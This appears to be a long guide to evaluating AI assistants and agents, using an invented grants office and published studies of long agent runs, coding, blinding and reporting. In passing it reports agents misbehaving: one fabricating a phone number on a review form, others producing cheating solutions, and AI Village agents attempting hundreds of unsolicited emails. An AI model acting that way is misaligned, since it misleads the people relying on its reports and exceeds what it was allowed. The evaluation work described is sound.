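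The office can code 200 summaries without a panel of models. Choudhuri and colleagues think their method adds little when two researchers could code everything within a week. The method is cheap, with the simpler version costing about $35 in model fees for 256 discussions, but the office would have to send confidential applications to three companies.

### When the criteria change

Coding assumes that the office knows what to look for, but people often work this out only while reading. A reader who began with no opinion about partner organisations may decide, after 30 summaries, that leaving them out is a serious fault. This is known as criteria drift, and it is a problem for a count because the reader judged the first 30 summaries more leniently than the rest.

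Choudhuri and colleagues close the codebook before the main round of labelling because otherwise "early and late batches follow different schemes". Their coders can't add codes, so they mark anything that fits no existing code as "uncovered" for the researchers to look at afterwards.

A critic could reply that this freezes the office's criteria when it knows least. Choudhuri and colleagues' test gives that view some support. The researchers had checked every code against its evidence, and when they read 50 discussions themselves, they found nothing that the models had missed. Yet when the three models applied the first codebook, 34 of its 80 codes fell below the threshold for agreement. The researchers merged and rewrote codes until they had 72, and the models labelled everything again. Dubois and colleagues likewise changed their definition of an indirect refusal only near the end of the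 process, when they compared the scanner's labels with a person's.

The office can reasonably expect the criteria to change and plan for it. It can revise the codebook as often as it likes while reading the first 40 logs and comparing the two coders' labels. After that it closes the codebook and notes new ideas on a separate list. If one of them matters enough to reopen the codebook, the coders relabel every summary. That takes time, but applying the new codes only to later summaries would favour whichever assistant came first. The office should also record when it made each change and why, because someone with a favourite assistant may choose changes that help it.

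After a hundred summaries, coders may apply the same written definition more strictly or less carefully, and version numbers won't show this drift. To detect it, the office can slip ten summaries from the first day into the last batch, much as it can show the judge some pairs twice.

### Whether to measure agreement at all

Some qualitative researchers think that a statistic like kappa is the wrong test. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, asked 22 people to chat with an AI companion over several weeks and then interviewed them about who had been in control. Two researchers first open-coded six interviews, looking for words such as "want" and "decide", and wrote a codebook with decision rules. If a participant only acknowledged the chatbot's suggestion, the researchers coded the chatbot's intention. If the participant acted on it, for instance by visiting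 a recommended place, the researchers added a code for human action.

Both researchers then coded all 22 interviews independently and discussed every difference until they agreed. They used negotiated agreement instead of a statistic because the study was exploratory, its codes were still emerging, and they considered the negotiation more valuable than a measure of agreement. This argument is serious because two people who discuss whether a remark shows the participant or the chatbot taking control may realize that their idea of control is too crude, while a kappa of 0.5 would only show that they disagreed. Two coders can also easily learn to agree on a useless category, so even a high kappa can be worthless.

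But negotiated codes, like the merged findings of the think-aloud studies, don't show how far the coders differed at first. The more senior or more stubborn coder may also have won most of the arguments. Coders who have already worked independently, as they did here, can calculate their agreement with almost no extra work and still discuss their differences afterward.

How much disagreement between coders matters depends on what the study claims. Readers can use the quotations to judge an interpretation such as "People experienced control as something they shared with the chatbot." But Yun and colleagues also report that 12 of the 22 participants changed their behaviour in response to the chatbot's. Another pair of researchers might have counted 8 or 16, and the paper gives readers no way to guess which. The office's claim that A omits a key fact in 31 of 100 summaries is also a count, and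 it may decide which assistant the office buys. Its coders should negotiate their differences, since the discussion will improve the codebook, but they should also publish the table of their labels from before the discussion.

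## Documenting one long run as a case study

The office could code 200 summaries because each takes only minutes to produce. In another invented example, the office wants to know whether an agent could handle a whole funding round, which means opening 60 new applications, looking up each charity, filling in the spreadsheet and drafting questions for the applicants. An attempt would take the agent several days, and the office has only a few rounds a year, so it may have only one run to learn from.

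Researchers who test agents on long tasks have the same problem, mainly because of cost. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who spent about $20,000 on having Claude agents write a C compiler. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures, which show some researchers running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. At such prices, few people will repeat a task 90 times to get a narrow interval.

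### What makes a test open-world

Kapoor and colleagues use the name open-world evaluations for tests of agents on long, messy, real-world tasks, which researchers assess by studying a few runs closely instead of scoring many automatically. They give five criteria:

| Criterion | Open-world evaluation | Typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Live users, services or platforms | A sealed test environment |
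| Complexity and duration | Days or weeks of work for a person, in many connected steps | Minutes or hours |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | A large set |
| Human intervention | People may help with obstacles unrelated to the skill under test | People only set up the environment |
| Method of evaluation | Mainly close reading of logs | An average score over many runs |

Whether a run counts as a case study depends on several criteria together. The C compiler project ran in a sealed environment, but it counts because it was one long task with some human help and a qualitative assessment.

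The test allows help because its purpose differs from that of a benchmark, which measures how well an agent does on average. Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can do with enough money and somebody to clear incidental obstacles, because abilities that are expensive and fragile today may soon be common. An office that reads such a report should treat the result as a best case, not as what its staff would get in everyday use.

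### Publishing an app

For the first test in a series called CRUX, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on the App Store. They kept the app simple because they were more interested in the paperwork than in the programming. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in compliance forms and get the app through Apple's review.

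The test counted as a success if the app appeared in the store. The researchers also recorded every time a person had to step in, and separated unavoidable help from help that reflected a weakness of the agent. They set up the Apple developer account and approved the final release themselves, since Apple requires a person to do both. The agent could ask for help at any time. The researchers told it that it was being tested, that avoidable requests would count against it, and that it could hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, without penalty. They told it about the test because they thought that hiding a test from a capable model is increasingly difficult, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knew it was being tested.

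The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. OpenClaw is a scaffold, meaning software that gives a model tools and memory. The researchers gave the agent a virtual Mac and its own email account, saved its actions, reasoning and screenshots, and checked on it once a day. The setup took about eight hours of work and $50.

They then did two dry runs, stopping before submission so as not to fill Apple's queue with test apps. These still exposed several faults in the scaffold. Dry runs matter more in a test with a single run, where a fault in the setup can spoil all the evidence, than in a test of 30 applications, where one broken reply does limited damage.

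In the real run, the agent built a breathing exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The whole run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without any prompting, the agent handed these checks to subagents (helper agents with less to read) and began to keep shorter notes. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400. The total therefore mostly reflects how often the agent was set to check for a reply, rather than the cost of building an app.

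In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an essay version of the paper, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues count two errors, one of which required human help. The agent couldn't find the login details it had received earlier and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them, and while looking for them, the agent found a stored key that let it continue without logging in. In the other error, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form. Nobody noticed until a later reading of the logs, and Apple approved the app.

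The researchers suspect that their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent end dates, since they had told it that avoidable requests would count against it. This is a drawback of counting interventions. If an office tells an agent to ask as few questions as possible, the agent may make up end dates instead of asking for them.

The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and one of its store screenshots has visible formatting errors. Apple's approval is therefore weak evidence of quality, though it was the success criterion. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the run did not show how the agent would handle a rejection.

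### Six days of AI research

The next test in the series ended in failure, which is harder to interpret than success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate because the data have changed.

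Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The answers weren't on the web, and the original authors had written the questions without hinting at promising approaches. These authors later reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computation on rented graphics chips, and the reviewers thought their first ideas sensible. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the work then went wrong:

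| Failure | How it showed |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | The agents dropped reasonable ideas after tests on small, handpicked or artificial data |
| Uncreative response to criticism | When AI reviewers attacked the design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims |
| Poor backtracking | Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction fundamentally after that |
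| Poor awareness of resources | Both left more than half of the money for the model unspent |
| Instruction drift | Both ignored rules on exploration time and length, and exceeded a nine-page limit |

Before the runs, 12 collaborators estimated the chance that the reviewers would at least weakly accept a paper, and their median estimate was 30%. If that figure was right for each of the two papers, both would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so the two rejections are only weak evidence against the forecast. The reviews and logs are much better evidence because they show what the agents did wrong and whether bad luck could explain it.

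The forecasts also prevent the researchers from claiming afterwards that they expected everything. Nine of 11 respondents thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Ten of 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take, and the logs showed such shortcuts. The office could collect similar forecasts in five minutes by having three colleagues write down where they think the agent will fail.

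To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the researchers repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program. They report that nearly all the failures recurred. The new agent again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new, although it used a real shifted dataset where the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones.

Some of the agreement comes from broad categories, though. "Poor awareness of resources" covers both the Claude agents, which left most of their money unspent, and the GPT agent, which spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The GPT agent also spent most of its run trying different hypotheses, whereas the earlier complaint was that agents settled on one too soon. The repeat is good evidence that another system also fell short on this question, but weaker evidence that it failed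 for the same reasons.

Both systems date from mid-2026, and stronger models have come out since. The researchers planned to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

### Keeping a record that others can check

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten earlier open-world evaluations and found that almost every one lacked something a reader needs, such as a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or the cost. The C compiler project shows why a clear statement of what is measured matters. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product well short of professional standards. Both could be right, because it was unclear whether the project was testing the ability to work independently for a long time or to produce usable software. "Can the agent handle a funding round?" is ambiguous in the same way. The office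 should specify whether the agent only has to fill in the spreadsheet or has to fill it in well enough for the panel to rely on it.

The record of help needs an entry for every occasion, with the reason, written when it happens. Here is an invented one for the funding round:

| When | What happened | What the person did | Counts against the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:40 | The charity register sent a code to a staff phone | Typed it in | No, the register requires a person |
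| Day 1, 15:10 | The agent asked whether match funding is "other funding" | Said yes | Yes, the guidance notes explain this |
| Day 2, 11:05 | The spreadsheet program crashed | Restarted it | No, though this is arguable |
| Day 2, 16:30 | A colleague saw that 11 applications were missing | Told the agent | Yes, and the agent had not asked |

The last row matters most. The agent would have finished with 49 of the 60 applications if nobody had looked, and counting its requests for help would not have shown this. Staff should also record ordinary remarks, because a question like "have you checked the scans?" is a hint.

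A summary can't replace the full record. The app paper says that four of the five interventions were not the agent's fault, but it gives only three causes for those four: a crash, the approval before release, and Apple's block on automated clicks in security dialogs. The essay version also mentions that the agent needed the team to log in to the developer account, which may be the fourth. An itemised list would have settled this. The researchers acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgement call.

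Whether human help weakens a finding depends on which result it favours. In the research test, people fixed a software bug, gave the agents an extra 24 hours and asked them to make their papers more readable. This help favoured the agents, so it makes the rejections more convincing, though it would have cast doubt on an acceptance. The researchers had also done dry runs on the same two questions and adjusted the scaffold in response, which could have inflated the agents' results but can't explain why they failed.

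Testers also need to disclose what they hoped to find. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that their expectations may have affected both the design and their reading of the logs. The reviewers weren't neutral either, since they had co-authored the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and had answered the same questions in their own way. One complained in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's own paper. Readers can take this into account only because the researchers published the reviews in full. His main criticisms, such as handpicked traits and a lack of figures, don't depend on that complaint.

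Outsiders can use the logs to check the rest, but the researchers couldn't release all of them. The paper on the alarm was still confidential when they published, so they withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for that question. It was the only question both systems had tried, so outsiders could not check the comparison between them. The office will have the same problem with applicants' data. It could let a colleague from another department read the logs under the same confidentiality rules, and publish the record of help, which contains little private information.

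### How far the admitted limits reach

Kapoor and colleagues accept that these tests can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Suppose A and B would each complete a funding round half the time. If the office runs each once, half the time exactly one will succeed, and the office will think that one is better. A single run of each could still reveal a difference in kind, for instance that B can't open the register at all. But the repeat of the research test changed both the model and the scaffold, so either could have caused even a clear difference in results.

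They also accept that human help makes an agent's success harder to judge, and sometimes decides the result. In one project in their survey, researchers asked two agents to train a small model to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that cheated. With human guidance, one of them succeeded. A report on only the guided run would have been quite misleading about what that agent could do by itself. Recording the help reduces this problem, but finding out what would have happened without it requires running the task again unaided.

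The logs of a long run can also be too long for anyone to read in full. They can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and at about three quarters of a word per token, one person would need some 5,000 hours to read 100 million. Scanners help, but they find only the patterns somebody thought to look for, and the invented phone number suggests that small falsehoods can easily go unnoticed. Reading the logs afterwards is also too late to prevent harm. In AI Village, another project in the survey, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend a second agent that watches the first and flags anything odd as it happens. As a simpler safeguard, the office also needs to make sure the agent can draft emails to applicants but not send them.

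The last limit is that the internet changes, so the same test may be easier a year later. The research test avoided this by using unpublished questions, but that works only once, because the paper on personality is now public and an agent with web access could read it. The office avoids the problem because each round brings new applications.

### Runs that nobody hears about

Selective reporting is a particular danger with long runs because readers usually see one result and can't tell how many attempts came before it. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, producing a research paper automatically is cheap, so a developer can submit many to conferences, announce the one that gets in and never mention the others. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 submissions would be accepted about 64% of the time. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees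 judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The number of attempts is often all a reader needs to put a success in perspective. The AI Scientist-v2 paper reports submitting three AI-written papers to a workshop, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. One in three is a modest result, which readers could not have learned from the equally true statement that an AI wrote a paper that passed peer review.

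Sceptics can also be selective, by publishing only the failures. The CRUX team has so far reported a near-complete success and a clear failure, which suggests that it doesn't choose what to publish based on the outcome, though two tests are too few to be sure. It also disclosed five runs on the research questions, including two pilots it thought too poor to send to the reviewers.

Announcing a run beforehand makes such omissions visible. Like a pre-registered plan, the announcement gives the task, the success criterion, the permitted help and the budget. For a long run it also needs a date for the report, the number of attempts that will count, and a rule for when a crash justifies a restart. Kapoor and colleagues intend to publish their plans and release a new test every one or two months. If no report follows an announced test, outsiders can ask what happened.

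A researcher can call a failed attempt a dry run afterwards. The app test prevented this by stopping both rehearsals before submission, so neither could succeed or fail by the test's own criterion. Where that isn't possible, the researcher can declare before each attempt whether it counts.

Publishing a plan can also affect the run, since an agent with web access may find the plan, and the people the agent deals with may behave differently if they know about the test. Apple's reviewers, for example, might have looked harder at an app they knew an agent had made. The office can avoid both problems by publishing only the plan's hash until it reports the results. If the first funding round goes badly and the office wants to try again in the spring, it announces a second run and identifies it as the second in its report.

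## Running the methods in sequence and reporting them

The grants office has about two weeks to choose between A and B, which isn't enough to use every method in full. It can still combine methods, because the output of one is usually the input to the next. Exploratory sessions produce notes about failures, which two people turn into a codebook. The office then rewrites the most important categories as pass marks for a frozen set of prompts, and a blinded comparison shows which assistant does better by those marks. Staff can check the result by using both assistants on new applications for a few weeks, in random order, and keeping a diary, because a summary that does better in the comparison may still take longer to correct.

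If the office froze its prompts before exploring, the pass marks would cover only the failures it had already thought of. If the sessions show that B can't open scanned forms at all, the office can also stop early and skip the blinded comparison.

### Keeping ideas and tests apart

If an application led the office to write a pass mark, the office can't also use that application to judge the assistants against it. Suppose assistants A and B each invent an end date in 10% of summaries. Over 40 exploratory applications, A happens to invent seven dates and B two, so the office writes a pass mark about end dates. If it then tests both assistants on 30 fresh applications, it should expect about three invented dates from each. If it adds in the original 40, the expected totals become about ten for A and five for B, and A will look twice as bad as B even though they have the same error rate.

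Generating new summaries of the same 40 applications only partly solves this, because faults that depend on the application will recur.

People also carry ideas over from the sessions, so the judge should be someone who took no part in them. Any applications that staff used to tune a prompt count as exploratory. After the comparison, staff will want to read the losing summaries to find out why they lost, and those applications then become exploratory too.

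*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a six-phase protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, suggests deciding at the start which tests will track progress during development and which are for the finished system. For the office, a spreadsheet listing every application and what staff have used it for is enough.

### A plan for the office

This plan is invented, like the rest of the example. It needs an organiser, two people to explore, a judge who will use the summaries, and a second judge for a short check.

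| When | Who | Work | Staff hours | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Organiser | Deals the 240 past applications at random into 40 for exploring, 36 for the test and 164 for the reserve | 3 | What would rule an assistant out |
| Days 2–3 | Finance officer and phone adviser | Two 90-minute sessions each, with debriefings | 10 | Which problems need a closer look |
| Day 4 | The same two | Label the notes separately, compare labels, write the codebook | 8 | Which three or four failures become pass marks |
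| Day 5 | Organiser and judge | Try the pass marks on the exploring pile, then freeze the plan | 4 | What the office will do with each possible result |
| Day 6 | Organiser | Generates 72 summaries, removes the names and shuffles them | 6 | Whether any summary is broken under the plan's rules |
| Days 7–8 | Both judges | One judges all 36 pairs, the other repeats ten | 8 | When to lock the verdicts |
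| Day 9 | Everyone | Opens the key and reads the judges' reasons | 3 | A, B, or the cheaper one |
| Weeks 3–6 | Staff who write summaries | Toss a coin for each new application and keep a diary | A few minutes per application | Whether to keep the choice |

The first nine days take 42 hours of staff time, which is a lot for a cheap subscription the office can cancel at any time but not much for a tool that will affect who gets funded.

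The last decision needs a rule set in advance, because the diary and the comparison measure different things and may disagree. The office might write on day 5 that it will keep the winner of the comparison unless staff spend at least five minutes longer per application with it. The office adds any new kind of failure in the diary to the codebook.

### One person with an afternoon

Someone working alone can do a smaller version in about three and a half hours:

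1. List 15 recent tasks and pick ten at random for the test. (30 minutes)
2. Try both assistants freely on the other five, and note every failure. (45 minutes)
3. Write down three pass marks and a prediction, and email them to a friend. (15 minutes)
4. Run the ten tasks on both assistants, and have the friend or a script hide the names. (45 minutes)
5. Judge the ten pairs. (60 minutes)
6. Reveal the names, count, and write up the result. (15 minutes)

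The report should state that the same person explored the assistants and judged them. Ten pairs are enough to detect only a strong preference, since an assistant has to win at least nine for a significant result. A tester who truly prefers one assistant 80% of the time would get that result only about 38% of the time. The tester can collect more evidence with almost no extra effort by tossing a coin to choose which assistant to use each time over the next few weeks.

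Ethan Mollick's 2025 post for One Useful Thing proposes something similar for choosing a model. He advises giving models a job interview on the organisation's real tasks instead of picking the one with the best benchmark score, partly because many benchmarks and their answer keys are public. In his example, several models rated the same idea, called GuacaDrone, and Grok and Copilot were consistently enthusiastic while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were consistently sceptical.

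The consistency is unlikely to be luck, so the models do seem to differ in how they give advice. But it doesn't show which model is right about GuacaDrone. An office that wanted an assistant's opinion on applications, and not just summaries, could ask it about projects the office funded years ago and compare the answers with how those projects turned out.

### What product teams do now

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, published in April 2026, Willem van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, in organisations ranging from tiny start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. The interviews took place between February and May 2025. The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices:

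| Part of the work | Practice | Interviewees who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| | Collecting users' feedback | 17 |
| | Working with subject experts | 15 |
| | Automated tests | 13 |
| Designing tests | Turning impressions into criteria | 14 |
| | Choosing measures the team can act on | 14 |
| | Building reusable tools | 11 |
| Organising | Agreeing on what to measure | 13 |
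| | Documenting methods | 6 |
| | Making the case for evaluation | 10 |

Some of these teams already work in roughly the order described above. One interviewee used vibe checks to find out what to look for, then generated many more replies with different prompts, models and settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate. Another, building a creative writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different fictional characters and scored each out of ten on whether it sounded like a real person, though she still called the result "based on vibes".

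The main finding is that 17 of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. Sometimes the feedback was too general. One tester found a team's chatbot patronising, but the team couldn't tell from this whether to change the wording of the prompt, the length of the replies or the chatbot's persona. In other cases the result was precise but nobody could trace its cause. A poor answer may come from the prompt, the model, or the retrieval step, in which the product looks up passages in stored documents and passes them to the model. One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for how well answers matched the source documents, and the best reply she got was that they would monitor the trend.

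The researchers offer three strategies, based on the more successful teams:

- **Plan the evaluation with the product.** For each component, write down its most likely failure, how the team would notice it, and what the team could change in response.
- **Keep interpreting results throughout.** Hold short regular meetings to update the criteria, and ask experts to explain why a reply fails instead of only marking it wrong.
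- **Change one thing at a time.** Record each change with its date, its effect and whether the team kept it.

The grants office can use the last strategy when A leaves out a council grant. The tester pastes the text of the relevant page into the chat. If the grant now appears in the summary, A probably had trouble reading the file. If it doesn't, the tester adds a request for other sources of funding. If that works, the problem was probably the instruction. If it doesn't, the model is the most likely cause. Each step needs several draws.

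Changing one thing at a time can miss faults that depend on a combination, as one interviewee described. If both the file reader and the instruction are faulty, fixing either alone may change nothing. The office can instead test all four combinations of the original and fixed versions on the same applications.

The counts of practices are rougher than they look, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and social media and relied on self-reports. But the complaint is fairly convincing because it was consistent across such different organisations.

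### Should informal checks give way?

Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that informal checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should support these checks instead of trying to replace them. They give several reasons. Companies make general-purpose models, while a team needs one that works in its own setting. Replies vary, and reasonable users disagree about which are good, so there is often no answer key. Familiar measures produce numbers, but teams can't tell from the numbers what to fix. New evaluation tools also take time to learn, often more time than they seem to be worth.

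Google took the opposite position when it launched Stax, a tool for testing language models, in August 2025. *Stop “vibe testing” your LLMs. It's time for real evals* (Wiltberger, 2025) describes developers who change a prompt, run it a few times and feel that the output has improved, but can't be sure because the replies vary. With Stax, a team uploads or writes its own test cases, then has people or a language model grade the replies by criteria the team sets. The team can rerun the test whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

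Wiltberger is right about the danger, and expectation effects make it worse than she suggests. But her post announces a product and gives no evidence that teams using Stax make better choices. Stax also relies on the team to define a good reply, and the interviewees often learned what a good reply was through vibe checks.

The interviews show that teams rely on informal checks but don't establish that they have to. Lack of time or training could explain much of this behaviour, and several interviewees thought their own methods were unscientific and wanted better ones. The researchers acknowledge that their backgrounds shaped which problems they saw as fundamental.

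Both sides want teams to end up with explicit criteria. They differ mainly over whether informal checks are still useful once a team has a systematic test. The GPT-4o update is a good reason to think they are, because testers sensed a problem that the existing tests didn't cover. But informal impressions are a poor way to choose between two closely matched prompts or models, and Wiltberger's advice is better for that.

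### Two public programmes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining three levels of testing in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes them. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its maker claims, red teaming puts it under stress, and field testing looks at how people use it in ordinary conditions. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025).

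The applications had to plan meals, plan trips, or discuss television series without giving away the plot. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a fixed script. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, for instance by revealing an ending. Field testers chatted until they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, combined ratings by 51 red teamers and 19 field testers with expert annotations of 196 sessions. Their scores for three applications run from 0 to 10, and higher means a greater risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its purpose:

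| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The researchers warn against ranking the applications, because each did a different task and the scores have no measure of uncertainty. The meal planner did badly on the script but fairly well with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real use.

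In NIST (2025), annotators answered five of the same questions about both the scripted and the field sessions, and their scores averaged 6.30 for the script and 2.84 for the field. Since the annotators also found far fewer problems in the field, users overlooking faults can't be the main explanation. The script is a likelier one, as it had only eight prompts for meal planning, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs that were as raw as possible. The small sample could also explain the difference, and because the overall score is the highest of the three, one small test determined it.

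NIST chose which questions would count towards the score after testing had ended, so the pilot was exploratory. NIST says future evaluations can make this choice at the design stage.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, that covers more of the sequence. A team describes its application and sets its criteria, and the tool generates test questions from invented users. People then label some of the answers, 20% by default. A language model suggests labels, but reviewers have to choose their own rather than just approve the suggestion. Three language models also judge the answers, and the tool counts a model's verdicts only if they agree well enough with the human labels. If no model qualifies, the team gets no automated score for that criterion.

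This is a sensible safeguard, but the threshold is low. A judge needs a macro F1 (the F1 averaged over the possible labels) above 0.5. In the pilot, people reviewed about 40 answers across four teams, or roughly ten per team. If half of ten answers are good, a judge that labels them at random with even odds will pass about 38% of the time, and at least one of three such judges will pass about 76% of the time. Some criteria have a label for every claim in an answer, which provides more data. Tan and colleagues present the threshold only as a local check on quality, and a team with few labels should set it higher.

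Eight testers used the tool in a three-week pilot. Five of the six who answered a questionnaire said it made evaluation more efficient, but the researchers didn't compare it with manual testing. The tool first generated as many unusual questions as typical ones. The team changed the mix after users found that it didn't reflect real use, a problem similar to the one with NIST's script. In separate experiments, automated judges did much worse when they had to score several criteria in one prompt, so an office that uses a model as a judge should ask it about one pass mark at a time.

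### A reporting checklist

Only six of the 19 interviewees in *Results-Actionability Gap* described documenting their methods, and a reader can't assess a test without that record. Carro and colleagues recommend publishing the final report alongside the original plan and explaining every departure from it. For a hands-on test, one page is enough. The entries on the right are invented. If an item doesn't apply, the tester should write "none" instead of leaving it out.

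| Item | What to report | The office's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Roles, which model they already use, what they expected | Finance officer and phone adviser explored; panel secretary judged. All had used A and expected it to win. |
| What they tried and dropped | Every session, criterion, prompt and trial run, including those that led nowhere | Four sessions found 11 kinds of failure and we tested three. We dropped "friendly tone" because two people couldn't agree on it. |
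| Model version | Name, plan, settings and dates | Names as shown in each menu on 11 May, paid plans, web access and memory off |
| Prompts and draws | How many, how chosen, and how many replies to each | 30 applications picked at random from 240, one summary each from A and B, plus six same-model pairs |
| Who knew the names | Everyone who could tell which model was which, and any check on the blinding | The organiser knew. The judge guessed right on 14 pairs and wrong on 6, and didn't know on 10. |
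| Deviations | Each change to the plan, when and why | One application was a duplicate. We replaced it from the reserve before judging. |
| Where the logs are | Location, who can see them, and who holds the plan's hash | Shared drive, open to staff only because of applicants' data. A colleague at the council holds the hash. |
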